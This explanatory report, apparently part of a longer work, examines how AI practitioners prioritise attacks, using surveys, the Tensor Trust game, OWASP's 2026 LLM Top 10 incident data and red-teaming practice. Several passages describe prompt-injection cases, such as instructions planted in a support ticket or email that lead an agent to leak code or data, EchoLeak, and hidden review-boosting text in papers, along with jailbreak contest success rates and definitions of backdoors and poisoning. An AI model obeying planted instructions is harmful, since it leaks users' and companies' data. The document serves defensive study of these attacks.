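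## What surveys of AI practitioners show

Most evidence on how experience and expertise affect judgements of risk comes from students, physicians, mechanics and homeowners. Surveys of people who build, attack or defend AI systems are more relevant, but they usually measure how worried respondents are about an attack and seldom cover what they would test first. People who know about attacks on AI tend to be more concerned about them. Those who have encountered one are not clearly more concerned, although their employers have more defences.

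### Knowledge, exposure and concern before chatbots

The closest test of how familiarity affects concern dates from before chatbots made jailbreaks famous. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. They gave participants a short description of each of several attacks, without its name, and asked how relevant it was on a four-point scale. Data poisoning and model theft were on the list, along with three attacks that get less attention today:

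- **Backdoors** are a form of poisoning that affects only certain inputs, chosen by the attacker.
- **Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it.
- **Membership inference** means querying a model to find out whether a particular person's data was in its training set.

Forty participants reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and they were significantly more concerned about the individual attacks than the other 99 participants were. The survey also included a made-up attack, in which altered training data deletes the model. The two groups' concern about this attack did not differ significantly, so the knowledgeable participants were not simply rating every attack highly.

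This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing about a hazard made it seem safer, but it doesn't establish that knowledge raises concern. Grosse and colleagues call the relationship a chicken-and-egg problem, because worried people also have more reason to read about attacks. A person's job could explain both their knowledge and their concern. Participants at IT-security companies were more concerned than others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference, and they may also have known more about these attacks.

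Even if knowledge does raise concern, it may not change how people rank the attacks. The knowledgeable participants were more concerned about all the real attacks, so they might have ranked them in the same order as everyone else.

Having experienced an attack was not significantly related to concern about any of them. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) reported that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning. In one of these cases, workers hired to label training data, fearing that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Two others involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the participants doubted were deliberate. The remaining 19 replies were too vague to classify or described other problems, such as data breaches and criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

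With so few cases, the survey could easily have missed a real effect. A simple comparison of 24 people with 115 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If only the five confirmed cases count, the difference would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection.

Participants who had encountered an attack reported more defences, out of seven general kinds such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. If exposure and defences were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012). Attacks may prompt companies to act, but companies with good incident response may also notice more attacks. The count also does not show which attacks the defences were meant for.

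Participants who considered an attack irrelevant usually cited their own circumstances. For poisoning, fourteen said that outsiders had no access to their training data, nine said that the attack didn't apply to their use of AI, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. These can be good reasons, since models trained on a company's own clinical studies, as one participant's were, are harder to poison than models trained on text collected from the web.

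A lack of past incidents was not among the five most common reasons participants gave for dismissing any of the attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that practitioners dismiss attacks because they have been exposed to them without incident, but people don't always know why they feel safe. Several years without an incident could have convinced those eight participants that nobody would bother to attack.

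In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that they feared poisoning more than any other attack on AI, which Grosse and colleagues also confirmed later. Many of those organisations saw attacks on AI as futuristic and were still very concerned about traditional security. Neither study asked about jailbreaks or prompt injection, so neither shows where practitioners would rank these attacks today.

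A more recent but much smaller survey also linked a background in security with concern about attacks on machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. It found no statistically significant link between a background in machine learning and concern. But the p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two measures of machine-learning background. With only 12 people, that difference is too small to show that one background matters more than the other.

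Kakkad and colleagues also asked eight of these people about particular types of neural network. Seven had experience with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and one had experience with generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic images. Four saw potential security problems in convolutional networks, and four saw them in generative adversarial networks. Experience with a type of network therefore had no obvious effect on how risky it seemed. The word "adversarial" may have made the second type sound dangerous, although it refers to two models competing during training, not to an attacker.

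Participants most often followed new threats through social media such as X and LinkedIn. If this is typical, practitioners' knowledge of attacks may depend heavily on what other people choose to share, which favours attacks that can be shown in a screenshot.

### Importance ratings and incident counts

Comparing what developers consider important with what actually goes wrong might reveal distorted priorities. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of information in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a study of people who build software with models that others have trained.

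They first asked 18 developers open-ended questions about their safety concerns and grouped the answers into eight categories. Another 86 developers then rated the importance of each category from 1 to 5. The researchers also sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, into the same categories, placing some reports in more than one. The ranks in the table run from 1, the highest, to 8.

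| Concern | Average importance (rank) | Incidents (rank) | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 4.56 (1) | 66 (5) | 7 |
| Data leakage from the model | 4.55 (2) | 18 (7) | 8 |
| Content of pre-training data | 4.52 (3) | 4 (8) | 5 |
| Data management | 4.35 (4.5) | 27 (6) | 4 |
| Malicious use | 4.35 (4.5) | 242 (4) | 5 |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 (6) | 440 (1) | 8 |
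| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 (7) | 283 (2) | 13 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 (8) | 270 (3) | 6 |

The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about −0.72, where −1 would mean one order is the exact reverse of the other. At first sight, developers seem to care most about the problems that occur least often. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers pay too little attention to misuse, since irresponsible use had the lowest importance score but accounted for almost a third of incidents.

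However, the correlation is weak evidence of bias. With only eight categories, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The importance scores are also close together, all between 4.21 and 4.56. If one of the 86 developers had rated fine-tuning data a point lower, its average would have fallen by about 0.012, enough to put data leakage first.

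A bigger problem is that the database mainly records failures that users can see, as Gao and colleagues point out, so it misses many problems with data. A car that runs a red light may make the news, but a developer who finds private records in a training set and deletes them probably won't report it.

This could explain nearly the whole correlation. The four data-related categories, which include leakage, have the four lowest incident counts and make up the top of the importance ranking. Importance and incident counts correlate at 0.4 within those four categories and at −0.2 within the other four. Correlations across four items mean very little, but neither suggests that developers have the order backwards. The overall correlation depends on the gap between data problems and the other categories, where the database is least reliable.

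Incident counts also leave out how much harm each incident did and how much of it developers could prevent. A developer can remove private records from a fine-tuning dataset but has little control over a manager who uses the finished product to decide whom to lay off. So developers could be right to rate the dataset as more important even if it causes fewer incidents.

The study provides little information about jailbreaks in particular. It groups them under "malicious use" with attempts to extract training data and information about the model. The developers' ranking of this category almost exactly matched the database, since it tied for fourth in importance and came fourth in incidents.

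Gao and colleagues also asked how often developers took various safety measures, on a four-point scale from not doing something at all to prioritising it "as a critical task". Developers tested models for bad behaviour, such as harmful output (average score 3.22), significantly more often than for data problems (2.95) or misuse (2.94). Yet concerns about datasets had some of the highest importance scores, so the importance ratings don't correctly predict which problems these developers test for most. Developers may deal with data problems mainly by cleaning the data, which leaves less reason to test for them.

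### What security staff mention without being asked

Practitioners can also show which attacks they are thinking about by raising one that the interviewer left out. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The interviewees came from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. All had experience with language models, and three were red-teamers.

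Late in each interview, participants rated five risks of using language models in their work: hallucinations, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance, and data leakage. The researchers had left out prompt injection and data poisoning because they wanted to list consequences rather than methods of attack. Participants kept raising these attacks anyway, often with strong concern, so the researchers reported them as an additional risk.

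Their reasons reflected different kinds of familiarity. One red-teamer had found a badly configured Microsoft Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary, and the red-teamers as a group were especially worried about AI tools with powerful permissions. Other participants cited demonstrations of prompt injection and poisoning. One engineer considered the risk high for public systems and lower for private ones, which suggests that the engineer was not just reacting to how well known the attack is.

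When people mention an attack unprompted, it shows that the attack comes to mind easily, but not that they overestimate it. Participants did not rate prompt injection on the same scale as the five listed risks, so we can't tell whether they would have rated it above over-reliance, the highest-rated risk. Thurner and colleagues don't treat how often a theme comes up as evidence of its importance.

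In Gao's study, 13 of the 18 interviewees raised harmful output, more than any other concern, but the survey participants gave it the second-lowest importance score. Across the eight concerns, the number of interviewees who raised a concern has a rank correlation of only about −0.15 with its importance score and about +0.5 with its number of incidents. Developers' priorities therefore seem to match the incident record moderately well when measured by what they brought up themselves, but badly when measured by their ratings. The interviewees and survey participants were different people, and eight concerns are too few for much confidence in either correlation.

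The interview format may also have encouraged participants to mention attacks. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that going through well-known risks may have made those risks more prominent to participants. A list of AI's dangers could also easily remind a security professional of others, and the interviewers invited participants to add further risks at the end.

Participants noticed that prompt injection was missing, whereas the mechanics in the car-trouble experiment barely noticed when researchers removed major causes from a diagram. Prompt injection may now be so familiar to security staff that they notice when it is left out. An attack that none of them thought of would not come up in the interviews, so this method is better at detecting famous attacks than neglected ones.

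In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked an open question about security challenges before describing any attacks. In about 130 replies, respondents mentioned poisoning only seven times, evasion three times and model theft once. They mentioned general data security and ordinary problems such as access control far more often. Attacks on AI may have become much easier to recall since then. But the earlier survey covered mostly machine-learning staff, and the later interviews covered security staff, who probably think about attacks more often.

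### What players tested after an attack

None of these studies recorded what people did after encountering an attack. The online game Tensor Trust did, though its players were not professional developers. Each player guarded a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model, while other players typed messages designed to make the model reply "access granted". Players could read every message used to attack their account, see whether it had worked, and try it on their own defence or on other players.

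Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They matched each attack a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the time but had not reached that player. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched attacks.

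Receiving an attack that failed had much less effect on players, who reused only 0.7% of these attacks. After adjusting for an attack's wording and popularity, Chen and colleagues found that players were slightly less likely to use a failed attack they had received than a matched one they had not received.

Players also tried attacks they had received on their own defences, which is close to red-teaming. They were about 7 percentage points more likely to do this if the attack had succeeded than if it had failed. Near misses, in which the model began with "access granted" but added other words (as in "Access granted! How can I help?"), made no detectable difference. Players seem to have treated these attacks as failures, even though they came very close to succeeding. The rules may have encouraged this, because the defender lost nothing in a near miss and usually earned a small reward.

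The game also shows why a study of familiarity needs a comparison group. Active players often change their defences even without a breach, so breaches may not fully explain why 78% of breached players who returned within a week changed theirs. Chen and colleagues compared breaches with failed attacks on the same player and found that a change within a day was only 3.3 percentage points more common after a breach.

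The changes seem to have worked. After players changed their defences, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points more than against other players. So players who concentrated on an attack that had beaten them may have used their time well. The game can't show whether they neglected a more important class of attack, because it consisted almost entirely of direct prompt injection. Breached players also learned immediately what had happened and how, which companies often don't.

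### The study that is missing

Searches of recent computer-science preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that surveyed developers or red-teamers on both their exposure to jailbreaks or prompt injection and how important they considered these attacks. Such a study may exist elsewhere, for example in a company's unpublished research.

Recent interviews with red-teamers address related questions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who design, build or reuse the collections of prompts that red teams use to test models. Some were motivated by jailbreaks that users had already tried "in the wild", others by technical or regulatory gaps. Starting with jailbreaks already in circulation could favour well-known attacks, but the interviews were not designed to measure this. Every participant in the Chinese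 study by Ren and colleagues had handled harmful AI output, so the study had no comparison group without that experience.

An experiment could separate the effects of the four kinds of familiarity. Researchers would recruit people who decide what to test at AI companies and randomly assign them to five groups. Random assignment would help show whether familiarity causes worry or worry leads to familiarity, because people's existing worries could not determine which group they joined. The predictions below follow from research on other hazards.

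| What the group does for a month | Kind of familiarity | Likely effect on priority of injections |
|---|---|---|
| Reads reports of successful injections | Knowledge | Higher, because examples come to mind easily |
| Attacks a practice assistant with injections | Hands-on practice | Higher, if vivid successes matter more than the lack of real harm |
| Runs a simulated assistant that loses money to an injection | Experience of harm | Higher, at least for a while |
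| Runs the same assistant and notices no harm | Uneventful exposure | Lower |
| Does unrelated work | None | Comparison group |

Everyone would then read about the same fictional company and divide 100 hours of testing among jailbreaks, indirect injections, poisoning, model theft and the other attack classes. More hours for one attack would leave fewer for the others, whereas participants in Gao's survey could rate all eight concerns as very important.

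To separate distortion from useful learning, half of each group would receive a sheet showing the expected yearly loss from each attack class and the share of that loss that different amounts of testing would prevent. They would also read that an outside team will do the testing, so their own skill with injections would not matter. With this information, the month's experience should not change which plan is best. If those who had run the assistant without harm still gave injections fewer hours than the comparison group did, familiarity would have lowered the priority they gave to injections.

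If the hours that participants give to injections have a standard deviation of 15, the experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-hour difference between two groups. That is roughly as many people as in the whole of Grosse's survey. Testing five groups, each with and without the sheet, would require about 1,400 people. A first study could give everyone the sheet and compare only uneventful exposure with unrelated work, which would require about 280.

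A month of simulated work can't reproduce years of running a real system, and losing imaginary money is less upsetting than explaining a leak to customers. Researchers should therefore also follow real teams, recording the hours they spend on each attack class before and after an incident and comparing them with similar teams that had none. If a breached team raised its injection testing from 10 hours a month to 25 while similar teams went from 10 to 18, the breach would account for about 7 of the 15 extra hours, assuming the teams would otherwise have changed in the same way. The records would also show which attack classes the team tested less to make room for this work, and whether it returned to its old plan a few months later.

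## Where the practitioners' vote and the incident record disagree

Surveys don't show whether practitioners worry about the right things, but comparing their rankings with recorded incidents is one way to check. OWASP did this for the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the most serious risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, which covers false output that a person or program might believe, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

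The most obvious explanation for the gap between prompt injection's vote and its incident count is that practitioners overrate it because it is well known. But the count could also be low because companies defend against it well, or because analysts record injections under other names.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to assign each incident report to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the incidents, or 86%, and the remaining reports had too little detail.

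The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is meant to reflect a consensus, and that a single noisy year of data should not outweigh the views of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when the vote and the incidents differed widely, but too little to change the whole list on the basis of imperfect data.

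Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, gives the old and new ranks.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
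| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the practitioners' vote and the incident record matched closely on sensitive information disclosure. In an OWASP press release (2026), an executive at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, names excessive agency as the clearest case of agreement. The vote and the record may have matched well on both risks.

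Prompt injection can't have kept first place through a weighted average of ranks. It came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so with weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for incidents, its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes the vote and the data as fully agreeing on sensitive information disclosure. If that means second place in both, disclosure's average would be 2, and it would have ranked first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as scores that reflected a large lead for injection in the vote, or adjusted for injection's low incident count.

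The same calculation fits misinformation better. If misinformation ranked tenth in the vote and first on incidents, its weighted average would be 7.75, close to its actual rank of seventh.

### What a count of incidents measures

Four quantities determine how many incidents of a given class end up in a record:

*recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share reported × share filed under that class*

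Modest differences in the last three can multiply into a very large difference in the count. In this invented example, attackers try both kinds of attack equally often.

| | Prompt injection | Another attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 4% |
| Share of successes reported | 10% | 20% |
| Share of reports filed under that class | 20% | 100% |
| Recorded incidents | 4 | 80 |

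The record contains twenty times as many jailbreak incidents as injection incidents, although only twice as many jailbreaks succeeded (400 compared with 200). Someone who used the record to measure successful attacks would underestimate the frequency of injections relative to jailbreaks by a factor of ten.

Vulnerability databases pose another problem because they list flaws in products, not attacks. A flaw normally gets one entry, however many people exploit it. A language model's general tendency to obey instructions in the text it reads isn't a bug in any one product, so it may never get its own entry. In this part of OWASP's data, "attempts" partly means researchers' attempts to find flaws, and the count depends on where they look.

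The count also leaves out severity, so practitioners asked about the most serious risk could reasonably disagree with it.

### Do strong defences explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, attackers make many attempts but few succeed, and the incident count is low because companies spend money on protection. The count would rise if they stopped.

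This could be true, but the low count isn't evidence for it, because we would see the same count if attackers rarely tried. Invicti tells readers that low counts mean the defences are working, but a company can't conclude that without knowing how many attempts it faced.

Comparing injection with sensitive information disclosure also raises a doubt about the defence effect. Companies have protected confidential data for decades, with much better tools than they have against injection, yet leaks rank high in the record. For the effect to explain the difference, defences would have to work far better against injection, which nobody knows how to fix. A partial answer is that many leaks need no attacker. An employee can paste a customer's details into a chatbot by mistake, which defences against attackers won't necessarily prevent.

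Some of the project's own experts are also pessimistic about defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models' ability to detect them is improving. Ariel Fogel of OWASP called injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

These statements are compatible with a defence effect if "success" has two stages, fooling the model and then getting it to do something harmful. Suppose 20% of injections fool a model, but restrictions on what it can do stop 95% of those from causing harm. Then 1% of attempts succeed overall. If attackers improve and fool the model 40% of the time, the overall figure is still only 2%. The system around the model, rather than the model itself, would be keeping incidents out of the record.

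If OWASP is right, poorly defended companies should suffer many more successful injections than well-defended ones facing similar attackers. New products should also suffer more in their first months, before developers restrict permissions and add checks.

Even if defences greatly reduce the harm from injections, that does not settle what a red team should test next. Suppose injections would cost a company $2 million a year without defences and $200,000 with them. The company should keep its defences, and practitioners who vote injections the "greatest risk" may be thinking of the $2 million. But the testing plan depends on how much of the remaining $200,000 further testing would prevent.

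### A vote that feeds the next vote

Practitioners may instead be overrating prompt injection. Successful demonstrations are easy to recall, which could lead practitioners to overestimate how common the attacks are, although experiments on ease of recall give mixed support for this effect. A public ranking could then amplify the error.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such a process, which they called an availability cascade. When people express concern about a risk, others recall it more easily and so find it more believable. Those others then express concern too, which makes the risk more prominent still. They distinguish two mechanisms. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people say what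 they expect others to approve of, whatever they privately think.

OWASP's list reaches enough people to start either kind of cascade. The project has more than 30,000 members, and people downloaded the 2026 edition over 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Readers give talks, design training courses and build products based on the list, and some of them will vote on the next one. A specialist might also worry that ranking injection ninth would make them look ignorant.

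An informational cascade could make a vote misleading. Suppose 40 of 100 voters examine the evidence and independently put injection first. The other 60 have no firm view, so they copy last year's list, which also put injection first. Readers may take the unanimous vote as the judgement of 100 experts, although only 40 of them assessed the evidence. If those 40 later change their minds, injection could still win with the votes of the other 60.

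Practitioners who vote on the OWASP list clearly don't just copy the previous edition. Unbounded consumption rose four places in 2026, which Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes to the practitioners' vote, and improper output handling fell five. Voters could still be repeating the established ranking at the top of the list only, because the first two entries are the most widely repeated and neither has moved.

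A cascade also doesn't imply that the original belief was wrong, and repetition may have preserved a sound judgement. Prompt injection reached first place before many incidents had been recorded, and the case for ranking it there rested largely on how language models process text.

OWASP could test for a cascade by showing the previous ranking to a randomly chosen half of its voters before they vote. If that half ranked injection higher than the other half did, the old list would be influencing the new one. The experiment would underestimate the effect, since many voters in the other half would remember the old list anyway.

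### Injections filed under their consequences

Prompt injection is a method of attack, while several other entries on the list describe the results of one. An email that uses prompt injection to expose a customer's file therefore fits more than one entry. If each incident goes into only one category, the count for injection depends heavily on whether incidents are classified by cause or consequence.

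OWASP's own diagram shows that entries on its list overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blog post in Chinese, describes the diagram as three concentric rings, with ways into the system on the outside, problems that amplify an attack in the middle, and the final impacts in the centre. An attack can therefore pass through three entries on the list. The four amplifiers, which include excessive agency and hidden context exposure, have dashed outlines to show that they can belong to more than one ring.

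The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), quotes an example from OWASP's entry on prompt injection that shows how easily this could happen. An attacker plants text in a channel that the victim's model trusts, such as a support ticket, and the model uses the victim's access rights to copy private code or the contents of a database. A reporter who knew only that a database had leaked would file the incident as a disclosure.

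Some incident records avoid the problem by allowing several labels. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) allows more than one OWASP category per incident and lists the attack method separately from the impact. It contained 7,725 incidents according to a June announcement, which is close to OWASP's total, but it is unclear whether OWASP used it. If OWASP's classifiers also assigned several labels and counted them all, misfiling would explain much less of the gap.

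The definition of an incident can also push the count in the other direction. The dataset includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and an entry for each type of probe in a popular testing tool. Researchers and testers who prefer famous attacks would add many injections to such a record without anybody being harmed. Injection would then look common for some of the same reasons it does well in the vote.

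Automated sorting adds its own errors. MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and finds that it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This suggests the model is about as reliable as an expert, but experts sometimes disagree, so the categories themselves may be unclear. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents, too few to measure how often a model confuses two particular categories. OWASP uses different classifiers, which could do better or worse.

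Correcting for misfiling would also not separate injections from jailbreaks, because OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, lists direct and indirect jailbreaks among the main risks under OWASP's prompt injection entry. We therefore can't tell from the OWASP list which of the two attacks practitioners consider more important, or whether familiarity affects the priority of each differently.

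### Which data would separate the explanations

Strong defences, an inflated vote and misfiling could all contribute to the gap. Each explanation leads to different predictions, which companies and OWASP could collect data to test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Attempts are common, and poorly defended companies suffer far more successes | Logs of attempts and successes from companies with different defences |
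| Inflated vote | Losses are small even where defences are weak, and seeing the old list raises injection's rank | The same logs, with losses, and a vote in which half the participants see the old list |
| Misfiling | Many recorded leaks and harmful actions began with an injection | A sample of incidents in which analysts label cause and consequence separately |

Checking whether injections were misfiled as leaks would take the least work. Analysts could reread 200 randomly chosen leak reports from OWASP's corpus. If 40 of those leaks had begun with an injection, the estimated share would be 20%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. But many reports won't include the cause, and analysts would need to count those separately instead of assuming no injection was involved.

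Logs are harder to obtain because companies have little reason to publish their failures. Companies also need to define an attempt the same way for their logs to be comparable. If one company counts every suspicious email and another counts only those that reached its model, the second will seem to face fewer attacks and have worse defences.

### Competitions and real attacks

Public competitions provide evidence about one of the missing quantities, the share of attempts that succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Of their 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about 3%, got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data. Most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

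A later contest focused on indirect injection and required attackers to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

The range supports part of OWASP's explanation, since some models resist injection much better than others. But the defences are far too weak to stop every attack. If real attackers were as persistent as the contestants, and the model were the only defence, we would expect many successful injections. Their absence from the record must come from fewer attempts, restrictions around the model, or poor reporting and filing.

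Neither contest measures the success rate that companies face. Contestants could try repeatedly, see what happened and improve their attacks, while someone who emails Ines's assistant may never learn whether it obeyed. But a criminal can send the same message to thousands of companies and needs only a few of them to be vulnerable. The requirement to hide the attack also matters for reporting, because a victim whose assistant gives a normal-looking reply has nothing to report.

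People also attempt prompt injection outside competitions. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. These were indirect injections by people with something to gain. But a biased review would be hard to notice and unlikely to appear in a database of software vulnerabilities.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a more serious case, EchoLeak, in June 2025. A single email could have made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The public vulnerability entry describes a command injection that allows an attacker to disclose information, so a classifier could reasonably put it under injection or disclosure. It would also count as one incident,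 although nobody is known to have been harmed.

These cases show that people try injections and that serious ones are possible, but they aren't enough to determine whether injection deserves first place. That would also require knowing how often people attempt injections and the competing attacks, and how large the losses from each are.

### Why misinformation shows the reverse gap

For misinformation, the first term in the identity is the number of answers the model gives, not the number of attacks, because a model can produce a false statement whenever anyone uses it. If an assistant gives a million answers a year and 1% contain a serious error, 10,000 answers a year could cause harm without any attacker. By comparison, the 10,000 injection attempts in the invented example above produced only 200 successes.

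Mend.io, which sells security software, argues that practitioners are used to looking for attackers and so overlook failures that don't involve one. Some voters may also consider factual errors someone else's job, and their commercial interests could matter too. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Security companies can sell protection against attackers more easily than a promise that a model will be accurate. This incentive would lower misinformation's rank in the vote but would not explain why injection ranks above other attacks, such as poisoning.

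Practitioners did not rank misinformation highly, which also makes it less plausible that fame alone determines the vote. Anyone who works with language models has seen them make confident mistakes, probably more often than they have seen an injection, so misinformation should have ranked highly if easy recall were enough to inflate a risk. The problem may seem manageable because people see many false answers without suffering harm. They usually see an injection in a demonstration of what an attacker could do, which draws attention to the possible damage. No one appears to have tested this explanation on the voters.

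The incident record may exaggerate the importance of misinformation, because a false answer from a public chatbot is easy to see, document and report. *RealHarm*, a review of publicly reported failures of AI systems, also found misinformation to be the most common hazard, but it relies on the same kind of visible incident. It found reputational damage to be the most common harm to organisations, as would be expected in a collection of failures that became public.

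Mend.io concludes from OWASP's data that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but incident counts alone can't support this. If 100 false answers cost a company $500 each and one prompt injection costs it $200,000, the false answers make up almost all of the incidents but only a fifth of the loss.

Misinformation could still become more harmful as models gain power to act. OWASP's leaders argue that a model's output now triggers decisions and actions in other systems, so a wrong answer can lead to a harmful action. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. When Ines's assistant could only draft replies, an employee could correct a draft that wrongly told a customer that a policy covered flood damage. Once the assistant can approve claims, it may make the same mistake and pay out money before anyone reviews the decision.

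## How rankings become red-team plans, and how to correct them

A ranking matters only if it changes what people test. If Ines ranks jailbreaks first, someone still has to decide what is in scope, choose testers, write their instructions, pick tools, record the findings and set the next budget. A distorted ranking can go uncorrected through all of these decisions, and any of them can distort a plan that began with a good ranking.

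### Scope and testers

The ranking may first affect who does the testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes choosing testers based on a campaign's goals and the company's priority areas. A company that ranks jailbreaks first will tend to recruit people who are good at jailbreaks, and they will mostly find jailbreaks. OpenAI adds that outside testers can broaden a campaign through their expertise or findings, but they can do this only if they have the time and permission to go beyond the original scope.

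In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team draws on more than 80 operations to recommend starting from possible harm instead of attack techniques. The team advises asking what a system can do and where people will use it, then working backwards to how an attacker could cause harm. For example, if a small model can't read text encoded in base64, testing it with base64 instructions would probably waste time. The same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

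For Ines's assistant, this would mean starting with a leaked file or a wrongly paid claim. A hidden instruction in an email could cause either, but so could an ordinary flaw in the claims software. Microsoft's team found an ordinary flaw in an AI video-processing application, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have reached internal systems by uploading a doctored file. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that many discussions of AI security overlook such older weaknesses. A plan that began with a list of famous AI attacks could easily miss them too.

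They also found that simple techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, or better. This counts against the instruction from the manager in Ren and colleagues' interviews, who told testers to skip documented attacks because engineers would already have fixed them. Rerunning a known attack is often quick, and it shows whether engineers have fixed it. So a team can reasonably test famous attacks briefly on every product and still spend most of its time elsewhere.

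Microsoft's lessons come from long experience, not a controlled comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't measure whether teams that started from harms had more findings per hour than teams that started from techniques.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team focused mainly on application security in 2021 but later tested increasingly for harmful content. They attribute the wider scope to the growing abilities of AI systems, and the greater workload to the number of new products. Their figures end in October 2024, and OpenAI's account dates from 2025, so neither can show whether the publicised incidents of 2026 changed what companies test. To show that, a company would have to publish the hours it spent on each attack class before and after an incident, along with any changes to its products.

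### What the instructions change

Testers also need to know what to look for. Feffer and colleagues, whose 2026 review covered 228 published exercises and methods, tested how much the wording of instructions matters. They used five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on making the poison ricin.

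This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five models, making 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, its method of refining prompts and the model that judged the replies stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
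| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Specificity | 18.3% at the lowest level, 16.1% at the middle, 17.3% at the highest |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |

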